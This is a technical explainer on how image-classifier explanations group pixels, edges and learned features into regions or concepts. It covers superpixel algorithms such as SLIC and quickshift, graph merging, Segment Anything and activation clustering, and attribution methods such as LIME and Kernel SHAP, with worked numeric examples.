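# Feature clustering in image models: grouping pixels, edges and learned features to explain a classifier's decisions

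## What feature grouping is and why explanations of image classifiers use it

Feature grouping, or feature clustering, is a family of methods for explaining the decisions of image classifiers. A classifier computes its answer from tens of thousands of pixel values, and an explanation that listed them all would be too long to be useful. These methods combine the values into a few larger units, such as a patch of fur, a wheel or a stretch of sky, and measure how much each unit contributed to the answer. A person can then check whether the classifier labeled a photograph "zebra" because of the animal or because of the dry grass behind it.

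A *meta-feature* is any group of lower-level features that an explanation treats as one unit. Most in this field are either *regions* (groups of pixels within one image) or *concepts* (visual patterns that recur across images). The *attribution* of a pixel, region or concept is a score for how much it contributed to one output of the classifier.

### From pixels to class scores

Almost all current image classifiers are neural networks. The input is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A standard input of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels and therefore 150,528 numbers. The network passes these through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called *activations*, from the output of the layer before it. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), the design behind much of the research in this area, a typical layer runs the same set of small pattern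 detectors at every position in the image. Its activations therefore form a three-dimensional block, with two dimensions for position and one for the detector, or *channel*. The last layer produces one score per class, and the scores are usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Classifiers for ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, typically have 1,000 classes.

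Researchers use loose terms for the visual patterns between the pixels and the label. An *edge* is a line along which brightness or colour changes sharply, like the border between a black stripe and a white one. A *texture* is a pattern that repeats over an area, whatever the area's outline, such as striping, fur or gravel. A *shape* is the outline itself, or an arrangement of edges such as the curve of a neck. A *part* is a piece of an object that has its own name, such as an ear or a hoof, and the *object* is the whole animal. These categories overlap, since a single stripe could count as a shape and a herd seen from far enough away is a texture.

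A fair working range for the number of units people can follow in an explanation is five to fifty, and fifty is generous. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports an experiment in which 125 online participants looked at photographs. Some of them got a list of 8, 16 or 32 named concepts and had to mark which ones were present, while the rest got example images instead of concepts. With 8 concepts, people spotted 71.7% of those present and spent a median of 17.4 seconds on each image. With 32, they spotted 56.8% and spent 46.2 seconds. When participants could choose the length of the explanation, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% wanted 64. These numbers apply only roughly to outlined regions, which may be easier to take in than a list of words, but a rough estimate is enough here because grouping has to reduce the number of units about a thousandfold.

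### Why scoring pixels one at a time fails

*Masking* is the direct way to find out what a piece of an image contributes to a classifier's decision. The analyst paints over some of the pixels, usually with a fixed colour, runs the classifier again and records the change in the class score. This requires no access to the inside of the network. However, masking one pixel at a time can give a plainly wrong result, as a made-up example shows.

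Suppose a zebra stands behind a tree trunk, so that the photograph contains two separate patches of stripes, one on each side. Either patch is enough for the classifier:

| Visible patches | Score for "zebra" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| Left only | 0.90 |
| Right only | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Hiding only the left patch changes the score by 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, and hiding only the right patch has the same result. Hiding a single pixel also changes nothing, since each pixel is at most a tiny piece of one patch. If the background contributes nothing, a pixel-by-pixel map of this image therefore shows zero attribution everywhere. Yet hiding both striped patches together lowers the score by 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, which is nearly the whole score.

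*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) describes the problem in general terms. When two perfectly correlated features both predict the answer, removing one at a time makes both look unimportant. Revealing features one at a time fails when the classifier needs them together. If it needed both patches to recognise a zebra, revealing either patch alone would leave the score at 0.05, and each would look useless.

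Grouping makes two solutions to this problem possible. Larger units are not enough on their own, since the patches in the example are already groups of pixels and masking each one alone still gave zero. But if both patches land in the same group, perhaps because they share a texture, masking that group hides them together and the group gets the 0.85. If they stay separate, there are few enough units to test in combination. Ten regions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of hidden and visible, which is a manageable number of runs. For 50,176 pixels, the number of combinations has more than 15,000 digits. Having fewer units also matters for Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over all the orders in which the units could appear.

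Real classifiers do behave like the one in the example, though less often than the literature sometimes suggests. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and looked for *minimal sufficient explanations* of the classifications made by VGG, a widely used CNN. A set of patches is sufficient if the classifier keeps at least 90% of its original confidence when zeros or a heavy blur replace the rest of the image. It is minimal if it contains no smaller sufficient set. Because 49 patches allow about 560 trillion combinations, the researchers used a beam search, which grows a few promising sets by one patch at a time and keeps the best at each step. About 80% of the images had a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, with ten patches covering about a fifth of the image.

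The number of such sets per image bears on the zebra. In the widest search, 18% of images had between two and five sufficient sets with no patch in common, and 31% did when two sets could share one patch. Shitole and colleagues also report averages of about two and about five sets per image for these two cases, which are hard to reconcile with their finding that 79% and 59% of images have exactly one. The percentages seem more reliable than the averages. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), which describes a beam search on 5,000 ImageNet images with the same grid, also reports more than one explanation for about 30% of images when one shared patch is allowed. So in roughly one photograph in five, an analyst could hide an entire sufficient area and the classifier would still have another.

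That rate comes from one older network and probably varies considerably between networks. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) found that traditional CNNs tend to reach a confident prediction from any of several small sets of parts. Transformers, the main alternative to CNNs, and ConvNeXt, a newer CNN, depend more on many parts jointly. The researchers traced much of the difference to normalisation, the step that rescales activations inside the network. Networks with batch normalisation made less joint use of parts than those with group or layer normalisation.

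Masking can mislead because a photograph with holes in it is unlike the images in the training set, so the classifier's score can jump for reasons that have little to do with the full picture. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives an example in which a small set of visible pixels is enough for the label "ladybug", but uncovering just 20 more changes the label to "adolescent newt". Blurring the hidden area avoids the hard artificial borders that a fixed colour creates, but a mostly blurred photograph is also an unusual input.

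Pixel scores are also hard to interpret, even when they are correct. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article about the CNN GoogLeNet, points out that a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it. Brightening a photograph changes almost every pixel value but leaves the content the same. A single pixel is also far removed from a concept like "Labrador retriever". Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2020), in *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features*, describe the result as an interpretive burden on the user. A heat map colours in the pixels with high scores, and the reader has to work out that a red smudge is an ear.

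### Grouping with k-means

The simplest grouping algorithm in wide use is *k-means*. It sorts items into k groups, where the user picks k, and an item can be anything that one can write as a list of numbers. It has four steps:

1. Pick k starting points, or centres, for example by choosing k of the items at random.
2. Assign every item to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its items.
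4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no item changes group.

For example, six grey pixels have brightness 10, 20, 30, 200, 210 and 250, k is 2, and the centres start at 10 and 20, a poor choice. On the first pass, only the darkest pixel goes to the first centre. The other five go to the second, which moves to their average, 142. The pixels at 20 and 30 are now closer to the first centre, so they join its group. The averages become 20 and 220, no pixel changes group on the next pass, and the algorithm stops with a dark group and a light group.

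Behind the steps is a quantity that no pass can increase, the total squared distance between the items and the centres of their groups:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in G_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

Here G_j is the j-th group and μ_j is its centre. The procedure always stops, but not necessarily at the best grouping. Different starts can lead to different results, so users commonly run it several times and keep the run with the smallest total.

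The outcome also depends on which numbers describe each item. Using colour alone, k-means groups a zebra's black stripes with its dark muzzle and any shadow on the ground. If each pixel's numbers also include its position, nearby pixels tend to stay together, and region-finding algorithms build on this.

### Regions, concepts and the network's own units

Explanation methods apply k-means or related algorithms both within and across images. Within one image, they group pixels into regions. A common type is the *superpixel*, a group of nearby pixels of similar colour. Across many images, they group the activations that a layer produces for image patches. Each patch is represented by hundreds of numbers, whereas a pixel has three. Striped patches from a thousand zebra photographs tend to have similar activations even if their raw colours differ, and a cluster of them is called a concept.

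The third place to group features is inside the network, where the items are neurons and channels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues for grouping them because a layer can have hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons, many of which respond together so regularly that a reader does better to treat them as one. As with regions and concepts, any grouping loses information, and a group that suits one purpose, such as summarising what the network detects, may be a poor choice for another, such as showing what would change its answer.

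Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation accounts for one decision, for example that a photograph scored 0.90 for "zebra" because of its stripes. A *global* explanation covers a whole class, such as that stripes generally raise the zebra score and grassland raises it a little. Global explanations need units that keep their meaning from one image to the next. This rules out pixels, since the pixel in row 112 and column 80 may be a stripe in one photograph and sky in another. A region belongs to a single image, so it is local too, but researchers can use regions to build global explanations. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) starts from minimal sufficient sets of superpixels in single images and works towards global explanations in terms of object parts.

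Concepts do carry over, but Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems*, object that a concept from an outside collection may not be part of the image being explained, so the user still has to work out what it corresponds to there. They prefer units that are elements of the image itself.

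### Where the terms come from

"Mid-level feature" began as a term in image recognition, unrelated to explanation. *Learning Mid-Level Features and Modeling Neuron Selectivity for Image Classification* (2014) credits the concept to Boureau, Bach and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Mid-Level Features for Recognition*. At the time, engineers designed low-level descriptors by hand, typically as summaries of edge directions in a small window. A mid-level feature was a learned combination of these descriptors that was still close to the image and did not identify an object. Apicella and colleagues use "middle-level feature" for the units of an explanation, such as superpixels, and the same group's 2022 paper extends the term to properties like shape and viewpoint.

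Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) use the term "metafeature" in *Metafeatures-based rule-extraction for classifiers on behavioral and textual data*, whose datasets contain no images. In one dataset of the Facebook pages people like, the average user liked 170 of 55,814 pages. A rule about a single page therefore applies to very few people, so the researchers group pages into categories. They want metafeatures to be far fewer than the original features, to be active in more cases, to preserve the information behind the classifier's predictions, and to make sense to people. They cite superpixels as the counterpart for images.

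Ramon and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick out news posts about atheism. Rules based on word groups showed that it relied on the posts of one man, Bob Beauchaine, whose signature contained words like "Manhattan" and "Bronx". This fault was much harder to diagnose from rules based on single words.

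## Grouping pixels and edges into regions

To divide a photograph into regions, an algorithm needs a rule for which pixels belong together. The simplest rules compare colour and position. Other algorithms detect the outlines between regions, learn from outlines that people have checked, or compare the activations that the classifier computes at each position. Engineers built most of the colour-based algorithms to speed up other image-processing work, and these algorithms do not use a classifier.

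### SLIC: k-means on colour and position

SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) is k-means with a restricted search and a special measure of distance. Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, describe each pixel by five numbers, two for its position and three for its colour. The colour numbers come from CIELAB, a colour system designed so that equal distances look about equally large to people. The user picks k, the number of superpixels, and the algorithm does the following:

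1. Place k centres on a regular grid, S = √(N/k) pixels apart, where N is the number of pixels in the image.
2. Shift each centre to the smoothest spot in the 3 by 3 pixels around it, so that it doesn't start on an edge or a noisy pixel.
3. Compare each centre with the pixels in a square of side 2S around it, and assign every pixel to the nearest centre that reached it.
4. Move each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels.
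5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. Ten rounds are enough for most images.
6. Reassign stray pixels that have lost contact with the main body of their group.

Because of the square in step 3, SLIC computes fewer than eight distances per pixel in each round, however large k is. With k = 50, ordinary k-means would compute 50.

The distance itself has to combine two unlike quantities. If it simply added them up, position would swamp colour in large superpixels and colour would swamp position in small ones. SLIC therefore divides the spatial distance d_s by the grid spacing and gives it a weight m, while the colour distance d_c stays as it is:

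$$D=\sqrt{d_c^2+\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2m^2}$$

With N = 50,176 and k = 50, S is about 31.7. Suppose a pixel lies between two centres, A and B. A is closer and B is a better match in colour:

| | Colour distance | Spatial distance | D with m = 10 | D with m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre A | 10 | 20 | 11.8 | 16.1 |
| Centre B | 4 | 30 | 10.3 | 19.4 |

The pixel joins B at the default m = 10 and A at m = 20, with the switch at about m = 13. Increasing m therefore makes superpixels less ragged and more compact, like tiles, but they follow outlines less closely. Achanta and colleagues give 1 to 40 as the useful range for m.

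SLIC returns roughly the number of superpixels the user requests, which is convenient for an explanation limited to fifty units. Its borders don't follow an object's outline reliably when the colours on both sides are similar. If a grey animal stands in front of grey rock, the colour distance d_c is close to zero across the outline, so pixels are grouped by position alone and the border falls about halfway between two centres. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) shows the same effect in a photograph of a ship, where SLIC cuts the open water into a near-grid. In another of the paper's examples, SLIC misses a monkey's tail. A tail a few pixels wide is much narrower than the grid spacing and may never get a centre of its own.

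Stripes cause the opposite problem. Black and white can differ by up to 100 in CIELAB lightness, while a spatial distance of S adds only about 10 when m is 10. Colour therefore far outweighs position, and the superpixels trace single stripes rather than the whole zebra.

More elaborate distance formulas don't seem to help. Achanta and colleagues tried one that rescales colour and position separately for every cluster, and another that measures the colour change along a path between two pixels. The plain formula was faster and followed outlines better than either. *Superpixels and Polygons using Simple Non-Iterative Clustering* (Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2017) presents a later version that drops the repeated rounds and keeps every superpixel in one piece from the start, which makes step 6 unnecessary.

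### Quickshift: climbing to denser points

Quickshift has no centres and no k. Vedaldi and Soatto (2008), in *Quick Shift and Kernel Methods for Mode Seeking*, treat the pixels as a cloud of points in the space of position and colour, and look for places where the cloud is dense. Up to a constant factor, the density at pixel i is

$$P_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

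where x_i holds the pixel's position and colour, and σ sets how far away another pixel can be and still count as a neighbour. Each pixel then gets a link to the nearest pixel with a higher density. Following the links from any pixel leads uphill to the densest point in the image, so together they form a single tree. The last step cuts every link longer than a threshold τ, and each piece that remains is a region.

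We can apply this to the six grey pixels from the k-means example (10, 20, 30, 200, 210 and 250), ignoring position and setting σ to 10. The densest value is 20, which has a close neighbour on each side. The pixels at 10 and 30 each link to it, at a distance of 10. The pixels at 200 and 250 link to 210, at distances of 10 and 40. The pixel at 210 links to 30, its nearest denser value, at a distance of 180. With τ = 50, only the link of length 180 breaks, leaving a dark group and a light group. With τ = 30, the link of length 40 breaks too, and the pixel at 250 becomes a separate region.

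The user can't ask for a given number of regions and has to adjust σ and τ until the count looks right. Changing τ doesn't require another run, because one run builds a tree that can be cut at different values of τ. In practice the range of τ is limited. An unlimited search for denser neighbours is much slower, so the documentation of VLFeat, a software library for computer vision, recommends searching only within a small multiple of σ.

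A thin object remains a separate region only if its colour differs from the background by more than about τ. If the difference is smaller, quickshift keeps the link from the object's densest pixel to the background, and the object merges into the background. For the same reason, high-contrast stripes split into separate regions. The density is nearly flat across a uniform sky, so small random differences determine where the cuts fall. Achanta and colleagues also found that the quickshift code they tested did not guarantee connected regions, which is a drawback for an explanation that presents each region as a single thing.

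### Merging neighbours in a graph

SLIC and quickshift apply the same tolerance everywhere in the image. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher, in *Efficient Graph-Based Image Segmentation* (2004), adapt it to the local texture. Their algorithm links neighbouring pixels and gives each link a weight w, the difference in colour or brightness between its two ends. At the start every pixel is a region. The algorithm goes through the links from the smallest weight to the largest, and if a link joins two different regions, it merges them when

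$$w\le\min\left(\mathrm{Int}(C_1)+\frac{k}{|C_1|},\ \mathrm{Int}(C_2)+\frac{k}{|C_2|}\right)$$

Here |C| is the number of pixels in region C. Int(C) is its internal difference, the largest weight in the set of links that connects all its pixels with the smallest total weight. The constant k, which is unrelated to the k in k-means, sets an allowance that shrinks as a region grows. The allowance is needed because a tiny region provides little evidence of its texture.

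With k = 500, a link of weight 6 between a patch of sky and a patch of grass would not merge them. The sky has 400 pixels and an internal difference of 2, so its limit is 2 + 500/400 = 3.25, which is less than 6. The grass has 250 pixels and an internal difference of 5, so its limit is 5 + 500/250 = 7. The same link would merge that grass with a second patch of 100 grass pixels with an internal difference of 4, because the second patch's limit is 4 + 500/100 = 9 and both limits are above 6. The method therefore treats a difference of 6 as a border next to smooth sky but as ordinary variation within grass.

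This is an advantage on fine, irregular textures like gravel. A zebra is harder to group because each stripe is wide and smooth enough to count as its own region. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher also ran the method with a more general set of links than the pixel grid, which let it extract a whole flower bed as one region.

A larger k favours larger regions, but users cannot set their number directly. *Graph Based Image Segmentation*, Felzenszwalb's code page, gives example settings of k = 500 with a minimum region size of 50 pixels, and k = 1,000 with a minimum of 100. The minimum removes specks, along with any real object that small, such as a distant bird or a short piece of wire.

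The rule uses only the smallest difference between two regions, so one faint spot in an outline, such as where a white dog's back meets an overexposed sky, can merge the dog with the sky. Using the median difference along the border would be more robust, but Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher prove that this small change makes finding a good segmentation NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. They report that the original rule works well in practice.

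Achanta and colleagues compared these methods on 300 photographs, each of which about ten people had outlined by hand. *Boundary recall* is the share of the hand-drawn outline that lies within two pixels of a superpixel border. *Under-segmentation error* measures how much superpixels spill over the outlines, as a fraction of the image's area. The times are for an image of 320 by 240 pixels on a computer of that period.

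| Method | Boundary recall | Under-segmentation error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.36 s |
| Quickshift | 0.79 | 0.20 | 4.66 s |
| Graph merging | 0.84 | 0.23 | 1.08 s, including a parameter search |
| Normalized cuts | 0.68 | 0.22 | 178.15 s |

The first three are close in quality, and SLIC leads mainly in speed. SLIC's inventors ran the comparison, though they used public code and standard measures. A bigger problem for explanations is that the scores are for about 500 superpixels per image, at least ten times as many as a person can follow. With 50, each superpixel would be ten times larger and more likely to straddle an outline, so all the methods would probably score worse.

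### From edges to closed outlines

Another approach is to find the borders first. An edge detector measures how sharply brightness or colour changes at each pixel and marks the strongest changes. These marks rarely join into closed outlines, so edge detection alone usually doesn't divide an image into regions.

The *watershed* method closes the gaps by treating edge strength as height, so strong edges become ridges and smooth areas become valleys. Water rises from every low point, and the method builds a wall wherever water from two valleys meets. Suppose the edge strengths along one row of pixels are 1, 2, 9, 3, 1, 4 and 1. The low points are the first, fifth and seventh pixels, so the walls go up at the 9 and the 4 and divide the row into three regions. In a full image the walls always form closed outlines, because water runs through a gap in a ridge only until it meets the water on the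 other side.

Each low point produces one region, and a noisy photograph has thousands of low points. Users therefore smooth the image first or remove the lowest walls afterwards. In the row above, removing every wall lower than 5 leaves two regions. Recording the order in which walls are removed gives a nested set of regions, which is the idea behind binary partition trees. Achanta and colleagues rate the plain watershed as fast, but say its regions are highly irregular and fit outlines poorly.

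*Normalized cuts*, the slow method in the table, uses edges less directly. It links pixels by similarity and weakens the link between two pixels when a strong contour lies between them. It then repeatedly splits the image where the links between the two sides are weakest relative to the similarity within each side. The user can choose the number of regions. The code that Achanta and colleagues tested ran out of memory on photographs of 2048 by 1536 pixels.

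Edge detectors cope well with gradual shading because it has no sharp step for them to detect. Fowlkes, Martin and Malik, in *Learning Affinity Functions for Image Segmentation*, point out that shading and perspective can make two distant patches of one surface look quite different, which defeats a method that compares patches by colour or texture. But edge detectors also miss low-contrast borders, and they mark every stripe on a zebra as strongly as the animal's outline. Later detectors reduce the stripe problem by modelling texture explicitly, or by learning to estimate how likely each pixel is to lie on a boundary.

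### Segment Anything: regions learned from labelled objects

The methods so far have no information about what a zebra is. Segment Anything (SAM), a family of neural networks from Meta, was trained on a very large set of labelled examples to outline objects. In the first two versions, the user points at something, or draws a box or a rough shape around it, and the network returns the pixels that belong to it. The third version, described in *SAM 3* (Carion and colleagues, 2026), also accepts a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", an example image, or both, and outlines every matching object. Its training data includes 4 million distinct concept labels.

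According to Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), SAM 3 processes an image with more than 100 detected objects in 30 milliseconds on a high-end graphics processor. The March 2026 update, SAM 3.1, mainly speeds up the tracking of several objects in video, so it matters little for explaining decisions about photographs. AI models proposed labels and outlines for the training data, and human and AI annotators checked and corrected them. The model therefore treats two pixels as similar, in effect, if annotators would assign them to the same nameable thing.

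The number of regions depends on the prompts. For example, "zebra" produces one region per animal, while "leg" produces several. A common way to divide a whole photograph without naming anything is to prompt the network with a regular grid of points and discard duplicate outlines. The resulting regions can overlap, since a wheel is also part of a car, and some pixels may not belong to any region. If an explanation requires every pixel to be in exactly one region, each shared or uncovered pixel must be assigned to a single region.

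Meta reports that SAM 3 performs poorly on specialist terms such as "platelet", especially in medical and scientific images, but adapts quickly with further training on a small amount of labelled data. It also can't handle long descriptions, such as one that identifies a book by its place on a shelf. For explanations, it probably matters more that named prompts find only what the analyst thought to name, and that whole objects are often too coarse.

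If a classifier relies on a photographer's watermark but the prompts are "horse", "rider" and "fence", the watermark ends up with the pixels that no prompt covers. A single region for a whole zebra can't show whether the classifier relied on the stripes or the outline of the body.

### Grouping by the classifier's own activations

Boubekki and colleagues form the regions from the activations of the classifier under study, collected at several depths as it processes the image. Deeper layers have coarser grids, so the method stretches every grid to a common size, which gives each position one list of activations per layer. It scales each list, as a vector, to length 1 and divides it by one more than the layer's number of channels. It then joins the lists for each position and clusters the positions with k-means. Two positions count as similar if their activations are similar, even if their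 colours differ.

The user sets the number of clusters, K, but one cluster can cover several separate areas of the image. In the monkey photograph, the white tail forms its own superpixel and shares a cluster with the white fur on the back. An analyst can mask the two separately or together. Masking by cluster could also hide both striped patches of the zebra behind the tree trunk at once.

The choice of layers affects the regions as much as K does. With only the shallowest layer, the regions follow edges and changes in brightness, much as they would with a colour-based method. Deeper layers give simpler regions that match objects better, but their coarse grids make it hard to place borders precisely or keep thin objects intact. The regions also depend on the network. The standard CNNs VGG16 and ResNet50 divided the monkey into three and six regions respectively, while a transformer produced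 many stray fragments. These regions are therefore a poor basis for comparing two classifiers.

The regions also change with the random starting point of k-means. Boubekki and colleagues overlaid ten runs and found that the borders varied around a recognisable average. Hierarchical clustering, which merges the most similar groups step by step, produces the same regions every time but takes much longer to compute.

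### When colour, objects and evidence disagree

One photograph from the same experiments shows a person with a car. The classifier's ten labels include "car" but none for people. SLIC and graph merging follow the strong edges and isolate parts of the person, and graph merging also makes a separate region for the door handle. Someone asked to outline the objects would presumably outline one person and one car. In one run with five clusters on the three deepest layers of ResNet18, a small network, the activation method put the person in the same region as the wheels. With ten clusters, it put her in a separate region.

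Boubekki and colleagues conclude that the person matters less to the classifier than the wheels do. That may be right, but the clustering can't establish it, because a large difference in activations need not affect the score for "car". Only a test of the score itself, such as masking, can show whether the person matters less.

Each set of borders would also distort such a test differently. If colour splits a wheel into tyre and rim, masking either one alone may not change the classifier's output. If the whole car is one region, the result can't show that the classifier relied mostly on the wheels. If the person shares a region with the wheels, a heat map marks the person as evidence for "car". Ideally, the borders would follow the evidence the classifier uses, but the analyst doesn't know where that evidence is before running the explanation.

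## Measuring how much each region contributed

Masking gives one score for each combination of hidden and visible regions. Turning these scores into one number per region is complicated because the effect of hiding a region depends on which others are visible. The two best-known methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, fit a simple formula to the scores of many masked images. Other methods compute attributions for single pixels and add them up within each region, or trace the score back through the network to the regions.

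### LIME: a linear formula fitted to masked images

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one decision by fitting a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates the classifier near one image. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for classifiers of any kind, including ones that sort text. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the default version for images:

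1. Divide the image into n regions, by default with quickshift.
2. Make a mask, which is a list of n ones and zeros, by flipping a coin for each region. A one leaves the region visible and a zero hides it.
3. Build the masked image by painting each hidden region in its own average colour.
4. Run the classifier on the masked image and record the class score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 1,000 masked images.
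6. Give each masked image a weight, which is larger the more of the picture is visible.
7. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the score from the mask.

The surrogate is the formula g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + βₙzₙ, where z_j is 1 if region j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{i}\pi_i\,\bigl(f(x_i)-g(z_i)\bigr)^2$$

Here x_i is the i-th masked image, z_i is its mask, f(x_i) is the classifier's score and π_i is the weight. The default code also adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which has little effect when there are far more masked images than regions. Each β_j is the attribution of region j, and users typically highlight the five regions with the largest positive values.

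Suppose a photograph of a zebra has three regions: the head (H), the striped body (S) and the grass (G). The grass never matters to the classifier:

| Visible regions | Score for "zebra" |
|---|---|
| None, or G alone | 0.05 |
| H, with or without G | 0.30 |
| S, with or without G | 0.50 |
| H and S, with or without G | 0.90 |

Three regions allow only eight masks, so sampling is unnecessary. If all eight have the same weight, each coefficient is the average score with the region visible minus the average score with it hidden. For the head this is 0.60 − 0.275 = 0.325, for the stripes it is 0.70 − 0.175 = 0.525, and for the grass it is 0. The intercept β₀ is 0.0125, so the surrogate predicts 0.8625 for the whole picture, slightly less than the true 0.90. It can't match every score because it only sums separate contributions. The head alone adds 0.25 and the stripes alone add 0.45, but together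 they add 0.85, and the surrogate has no term for the extra 0.15.

The weights are what make LIME "local". If t is the hidden share of the regions, the default weight is

$$\pi=\exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-t}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

with the width ν set to 0.25. An image with a tenth of its regions hidden has a weight of 0.98, one with half of them hidden 0.50, and one with nine tenths hidden 0.02. But coin flips almost never produce an image with only a tenth hidden. Quickshift gave Garreau and Mardaoui about 60 regions per photograph, and with 60 regions more than 95% of masks hide between 22 and 38. The surrogate therefore mostly describes how the classifier behaves when about half of the picture is missing. The procedure in the 2016 paper covers a wider range, since it also picks the number of visible regions at random.

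Ribeiro and colleagues point out that some behaviour cannot be explained by showing and hiding regions. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single region is responsible, because the tone covers the whole image. A linear surrogate can also fail when the regions interact strongly, so they suggest checking how well it fits the masked images and showing the user the result.

### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

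The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. In an explanation the players are regions and the winnings are the change in the score. Imagine revealing the regions one at a time, starting from a fully masked image. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it appears, over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\bigr]$$

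N is the set of all n regions, T is a set of regions already visible when region i appears, |T| is the number of regions in T, and v(T) is the score when only those regions are visible. The weight is the probability that the regions that come before region i in a random order are exactly those in T. All n possible sizes of T are equally likely, and there are C(n−1, |T|) possible sets of size |T|.

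In the zebra photograph, only the order of the head (H) and stripes (S) matters. The head adds 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 if it appears before the stripes and 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 if it appears after them, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.325. The stripes add 0.45 if they appear first and 0.60 if they appear second, so their Shapley value is 0.525. The grass gets 0. The three values sum to 0.85, the full difference between the masked and the complete image. For the earlier zebra behind a tree trunk, where hiding either striped patch alone changed nothing, each patch has a Shapley value of 0.425.

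Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue that when an explanation adds up one contribution per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. First, the contributions plus a base value must equal the classifier's output. Second, features absent from the input must get zero. Third, the contributions must be consistent, meaning that if one classifier responds at least as strongly as another to a region in every combination, the region's contribution must not be lower for that classifier. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee the first or third condition.

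The same paper shows how to get Shapley values from LIME's regression by changing the weights. This is *Kernel SHAP*. A mask with |T| visible regions gets the weight

$$\pi(T)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|T|}\,|T|\,(n-|T|)}$$

The weight is infinite when all regions are visible or all are hidden, so the surrogate has to match the classifier's scores for those two masks exactly. Among the other masks, those that show nearly all or nearly none of the regions have the most weight. With ten regions, a mask that shows one region has 70 times the weight of a mask that shows five.

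For the zebra, the two exact matches fix the intercept at 0.05 and the sum of the attributions, h + s + g, at 0.85. The other six masks each have a weight of 1/3. With only the head visible, the surrogate predicts 0.05 + h and the true score is 0.30, so the error is h − 0.25. With only the head hidden, it predicts 0.90 − h and the true score is 0.50, so the error is 0.40 − h. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest when h is halfway between 0.25 and 0.40, at 0.325. The same calculation on the other four masks gives s = 0.525 and g = 0, and the three values add up to 0.85 as required.

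These are also the coefficients from the regression with equal weights, but only because no more than two regions interact. If the classifier outputs 1 when three regions are all visible and 0 otherwise, each region has a Shapley value of 1/3, its chance of being the last to appear in a random order. The equal-weight regression gives each region 1/4, the chance that both of the others are visible when a coin flip decides whether each is shown. Its surrogate predicts 0.5 for the complete picture, whose real score is 1. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) places both methods in a family of regressions in which different weights produce different, recognisable ways of sharing out joint effects. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that LIME's exponential weights and the Shapley weights divide non-linear effects quite differently.

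Exact Shapley values require a score for every mask, which for fifty regions means about 10¹⁵ runs. In practice, Kernel SHAP therefore uses a sample of masks, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the resulting estimates have bias and variance. In tests on decision trees, *An unexpected unity* still found regression much more accurate than averaging over a sample of orders. The Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for regions already sorted into groups, also reduces the computation.

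### What LIME responds to in an image

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what LIME's coefficients converge to as the number of masked images grows. The general formula is complicated, but for a large ν, when all masked images have nearly the same weight, it reduces to

$$\beta_j=2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\bigr)$$

This is twice the difference between the average score with region j visible and the average over all masked images. For the zebra's head it gives 2 × (0.60 − 0.4375) = 0.325, as before. Their proof of convergence is little help in deciding how many masked images are enough, because the bound contains the factor e^(4/ν²), about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default width. They acknowledge that the bound gives poor control when ν is small or there are many regions.

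Garreau and Mardaoui then applied LIME to classifiers simple enough that the right answer is known. One is a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than some threshold and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one region, that region gets a coefficient of 1 and the rest get 0. If it spreads over p regions, each gets about 1/2^(p−1) when ν is large. This even split is sensible for two regions, which get 1/2 each, but less so for more regions, although they regard it as sensible in general. With five regions, the coefficients are 1/16 each and add up to only 0.31, whereas the Shapley values would be 1/5 each.

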